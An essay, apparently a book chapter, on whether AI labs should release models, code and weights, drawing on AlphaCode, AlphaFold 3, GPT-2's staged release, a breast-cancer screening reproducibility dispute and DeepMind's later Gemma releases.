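In February 2022, between the Gopher and Chinchilla papers, DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve competition problems. Contestants in these competitions write a program from a task description and submit it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on competition problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode generates many programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the description, groups the rest and submits up to ten.

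DeepMind kept the model but released CodeContests, the problems, solutions and tests that Li and colleagues had used to fine-tune and evaluate it. Earlier datasets had too few tests per problem, so incorrect programs could pass. For example, if every test of a sorting program uses a short list, a program that fails on long lists will pass. Li and colleagues estimated that 30–60% of apparent solutions in existing datasets were false positives of this kind. They generated more tests for CodeContests, which cut the rate to 4%. They also made sure that every training problem was older than every evaluation problem, so that a model could not score well by reproducing solutions from its training data.

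AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems in CodeContests. Earlier systems had solved about 1–5%, but on other datasets, so the comparison is rough. AlphaCode ranked within the top 54.3% on average in simulated entries to ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants.

Other researchers could use CodeContests to inspect the tests, look for remaining false positives and compare their own models with AlphaCode's reported score of 34.2%. They could not reproduce that score, run AlphaCode on newer problems or reword a problem to see whether its answer changed. Rewording problems would have tested Li and colleagues' conclusion that AlphaCode relied on the descriptions and did not copy solutions from its training data. Anyone comparing models also had to consider how much computation each one used, because AlphaCode solved more problems when it generated more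 attempts.

Li and colleagues presented CodeContests as part of an effort to make evaluation rigorous. That is a good reason to release a test, but it has no bearing on whether to release the model. As with the StarCraft II environment, DeepMind gained a common benchmark for the field without giving competitors a strong system. DeepMind scraped much of CodeContests from Codeforces, so scraping alone did not stop the company from sharing data.

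### AlphaFold 3 and the limits of the precedent

The AlphaFold 2 release did not set a precedent for AlphaFold 3, which could predict how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 with pseudocode but no runnable code or weights. Instead, the company, by then called Google DeepMind, offered a web server for non-commercial use that allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules.

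Scientists protested within a week. In a letter to *Nature*, described in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, they argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Roland Dunbrack, who signed the letter, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. By 28 May more than 1,000 people had signed.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and considers many factors, including biosecurity. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, gave a commercial reason, saying that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". In Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, the computer scientist Bryce Johnson pointed out that DeepMind had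 never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. The company did publish Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) separately, so it had considered the subject. The ban on new drug-like molecules fits the commercial explanation well, since it removed the feature most useful to a rival drug company, although it would also have hindered someone looking for a poison.

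Johnson contrasted this with AlphaMissense, a 2023 DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. DeepMind released source code for AlphaMissense but held back parts of the model, saying this was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

After the protest, Kohli promised a downloadable AlphaFold 3 for academics within six months. DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024, on narrower terms than AlphaFold 2's. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes terms that limit the weights and their output to non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organisations. Academics must request the weights, and DeepMind decides whether to grant each request, according to Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available*.

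| Release | Code | Weights | Commercial use of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Inference code | Anyone could download them | No |
| AlphaFold 2, January 2022 | Inference code | Anyone could download them | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Pseudocode only | None, web server instead | No weights to use |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Inference code | Academics could request them | No |

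By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though many of its members had moved to other work more than a year earlier. The database and the prediction server remained available, and independent groups had built their own versions and extensions of AlphaFold 3. Moult told Scientific American that the team's break-up would not seriously reduce the usefulness of the work, "because other people are now doing it, too".

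## Does withholding a model make it safer, and what did GPT-2 show?

DeepMind said it had weighed the risk of misuse before openly releasing AlphaFold 2, but it published no comparable judgement for Gopher or Chinchilla. OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to prevent harm by withholding a language model. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model, then released it in stages over almost nine months.

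### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training code and the training text, and released a paper, a model about a twelfth of the size and the code to run it.

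| Date in 2019 | Largest model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Paper and inference code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a basic detector of GPT-2's writing |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model-sharing agreement for other labs to copy |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

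In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision publicly again in six months. It adopted "staged release" as a policy in May. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the original decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divided possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. The researchers monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few announced plans to do so, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers found no large-scale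 misuse and nobody clearly sharing malicious code. State-backed groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI could hardly observe them.

OpenAI also gave four research institutions private access to the larger models. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-weight model 6.72 and the 355-million-weight model 6.07. In its November announcement, OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest models' scores made it more inclined to release the full model, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

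By then, withholding the full model was no longer keeping the technology from people who wanted it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published theirs, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions.

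So OpenAI kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months, not nine. That delay gave researchers time to build detectors and study the smaller models, but whether it prevented any harm is unclear. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be worth misusing, or that the misuse was hidden. The second explanation seems the most likely to me​—

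OpenAI struggled to get consistently convincing messages from the model without close human oversight, but the monitoring could not rule out the other two.

Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, a post on DeepMind's website, used GPT-2 as an example of strikingly plausible machine writing. They warned that people could misuse such models and welcomed discussions about limiting access to them. So DeepMind researchers had considered the problem more than two years before the Gopher paper, but this does not show why DeepMind withheld Gopher.

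Outsiders could judge OpenAI's decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 because the company gave a reason, reported what it found and eventually released the model. In the model cards for Gopher and Chinchilla, DeepMind gave no reason for withholding the models and no conditions under which it might reconsider. OpenAI did not take the same approach with its next model, GPT-3, but kept the weights and sold access.

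### The case for openness

Scientists need to check one another's results, and a dispute over breast-cancer screening shows how hard this is without code or weights. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) reported that an AI system outperformed individual specialists at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). On American data, it reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. DeepMind presented the study, which is usually described as Google Health's, on its own website as joint work, and Demis Hassabis was a co-author.

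Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody could reproduce McKinney and colleagues' study from its text. The system combined three neural networks, and for two of them the paper omitted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. McKinney and colleagues had said they could not release the training code because it depended on Google's internal tools. The critics replied that McKinney's team could still have published the code for others to read, or shown how it worked on a small public dataset. Without such material, they wrote, the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology".

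In a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, McKinney and six Google Health colleagues supplied the missing settings. They pointed out that researchers could apply for access to the study's largest dataset, and that much of the code built on software Google had already released. They gave several reasons for withholding the trained model. Regulators would probably class it as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could endanger patients. Its weights might reveal information about the people in the training data. They also argued that medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

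The critics were right about the missing settings, as the correction showed. Google's concerns about patients are good reasons not to let any clinic download the model, but independent investigators could still check the analysis, as the critics more modestly proposed. Hospitals can also test a system whose weights are private. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of a later version of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. A trial at 12 sites then showed that the system needed recalibrating for the images it received in practice. Such tests are more useful to patients than rerunning the original code, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

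Outside researchers also need access to find a model's dangers. GPT-2's release showed that a lab can provide some of this access without publishing the weights. OpenAI released about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting, which let anyone work on detecting machine-written text. Its partners could study the larger models directly, but their contract required them to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submission and get its approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

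*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that auditors with private access to a model may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral board to decide who can examine a model before its full release. That would answer much of the objection to private access, though a small group of approved auditors could still miss problems that thousands of users would find.

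A third argument concerns power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values. Open weights let universities, small companies and governments use a model without its maker's permission. They do much less to help others build the next model, which also takes data, engineers and computing power.

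### The case for caution

Publishing research can help people prevent misuse as well as commit it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to compare the two effects. Publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they have the skill and resources to use the research but could not have discovered the same thing themselves. Defenders gain if they learn something new and a workable defence exists that they can put into use with little effort or expense.

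Many AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

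Detectors are only a partial answer. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. Researchers built another model, Grover, to write fake news that they could study. They found that if an attacker discarded every article that a detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publishing would help misuse more than prevent it. This undermines the claim that openness is automatically safer. It does not by itself settle whether a lab should publish, because they did not count the wider scientific and economic benefits of openness.

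Withholding a model also has the advantage of being reversible, since a lab can release it later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to wait while researchers test a model, but a weaker reason never to release it. Waiting requires good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

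The remaining argument, made by Bostrom (2017) in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, is that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time that advanced AI arrives. A developer with a long lead can pause for safety tests and stay ahead, but one with a rival close behind may lose the race by pausing. The paper is not a general case for secrecy. Bostrom expected most short-term effects of greater openness to be good, and thought openness about safety measures and goals looked beneficial in both the short and long term.

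### Weights, methods and who can use them

The arguments about misuse and racing apply to different parts of a release, because withholding weights stops people from using a model directly, while withholding a method slows groups that could build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar distinction, which can be compared with how DeepMind handled its leading systems.

| What a lab releases | Who gains most | DeepMind's usual practice, 2016–2022 |
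|---|---|---|
| Scientific insight | Expert groups that had not quite made the discovery | Published in detail |
| Code | Less expert groups, since experts can rebuild it from the paper | Mostly withheld |
| Weights | Groups that cannot afford the training | Withheld, except for AlphaFold 2 |

DeepMind's practice was therefore better suited to preventing misuse by people with little money than to slowing a race. A spammer could not have trained Gopher from its paper, but a large company or a government might have, just as Facebook had rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go. The Chinchilla paper helped such rivals even more.

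How long withheld weights remain a barrier depends mainly on how hard it is to train an equivalent model. Two determined students could do this for GPT-2 within months. Gopher had almost 190 times as many weights and was trained on far more text, so far fewer people could have reproduced it. Withholding Gopher therefore probably did more to limit direct misuse than withholding GPT-2 had.

Hassabis's reason for publishing Chinchilla's findings was that others already knew them. This partly fits Shevlane and Dafoe's test, under which publishing does less harm the more a rival or attacker already knows. But Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the related excuse that another lab would soon publish anyway, because every lab could use it. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

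### DeepMind's position after 2022

In January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that the field had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read others' research without contributing any. He suggested that AI's culture of open publication might have to end. DeepMind's practice of withholding model weights had not addressed this concern, because others could still learn its methods from published papers.

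In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and they linked the changes to competition. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing research and that its teams could still publish under the updated policies. In January 2026 Hassabis said that commercial pressure limited what the company could share, much as Pushmeet Kohli had said of AlphaFold 3. These statements make competition a more plausible explanation for DeepMind's earlier secrecy, but the company was under less commercial pressure when it withheld AlphaGo.

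Meanwhile, Google DeepMind began releasing weights in February 2024 with Gemma, a family of open-weight models smaller than its flagship Gemini models. The early versions came with Google's own licence, which prohibited certain uses. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, uses Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the software. While releasing these weights, the company was restricting what it published about some of its methods. It had published the methods behind Gopher and Chinchilla but not their weights.

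The first Gemma models were comparable to the ones DeepMind had kept private. The version with about 7 billion weights scored 64.3% on MMLU, above the much larger Gopher's 60.0%. By then Meta and the French company Mistral had released models of similar ability, so Gemma gave potential misusers little they could not already download. Google DeepMind continued to withhold the weights of Gemini, for which rivals had no free substitute.
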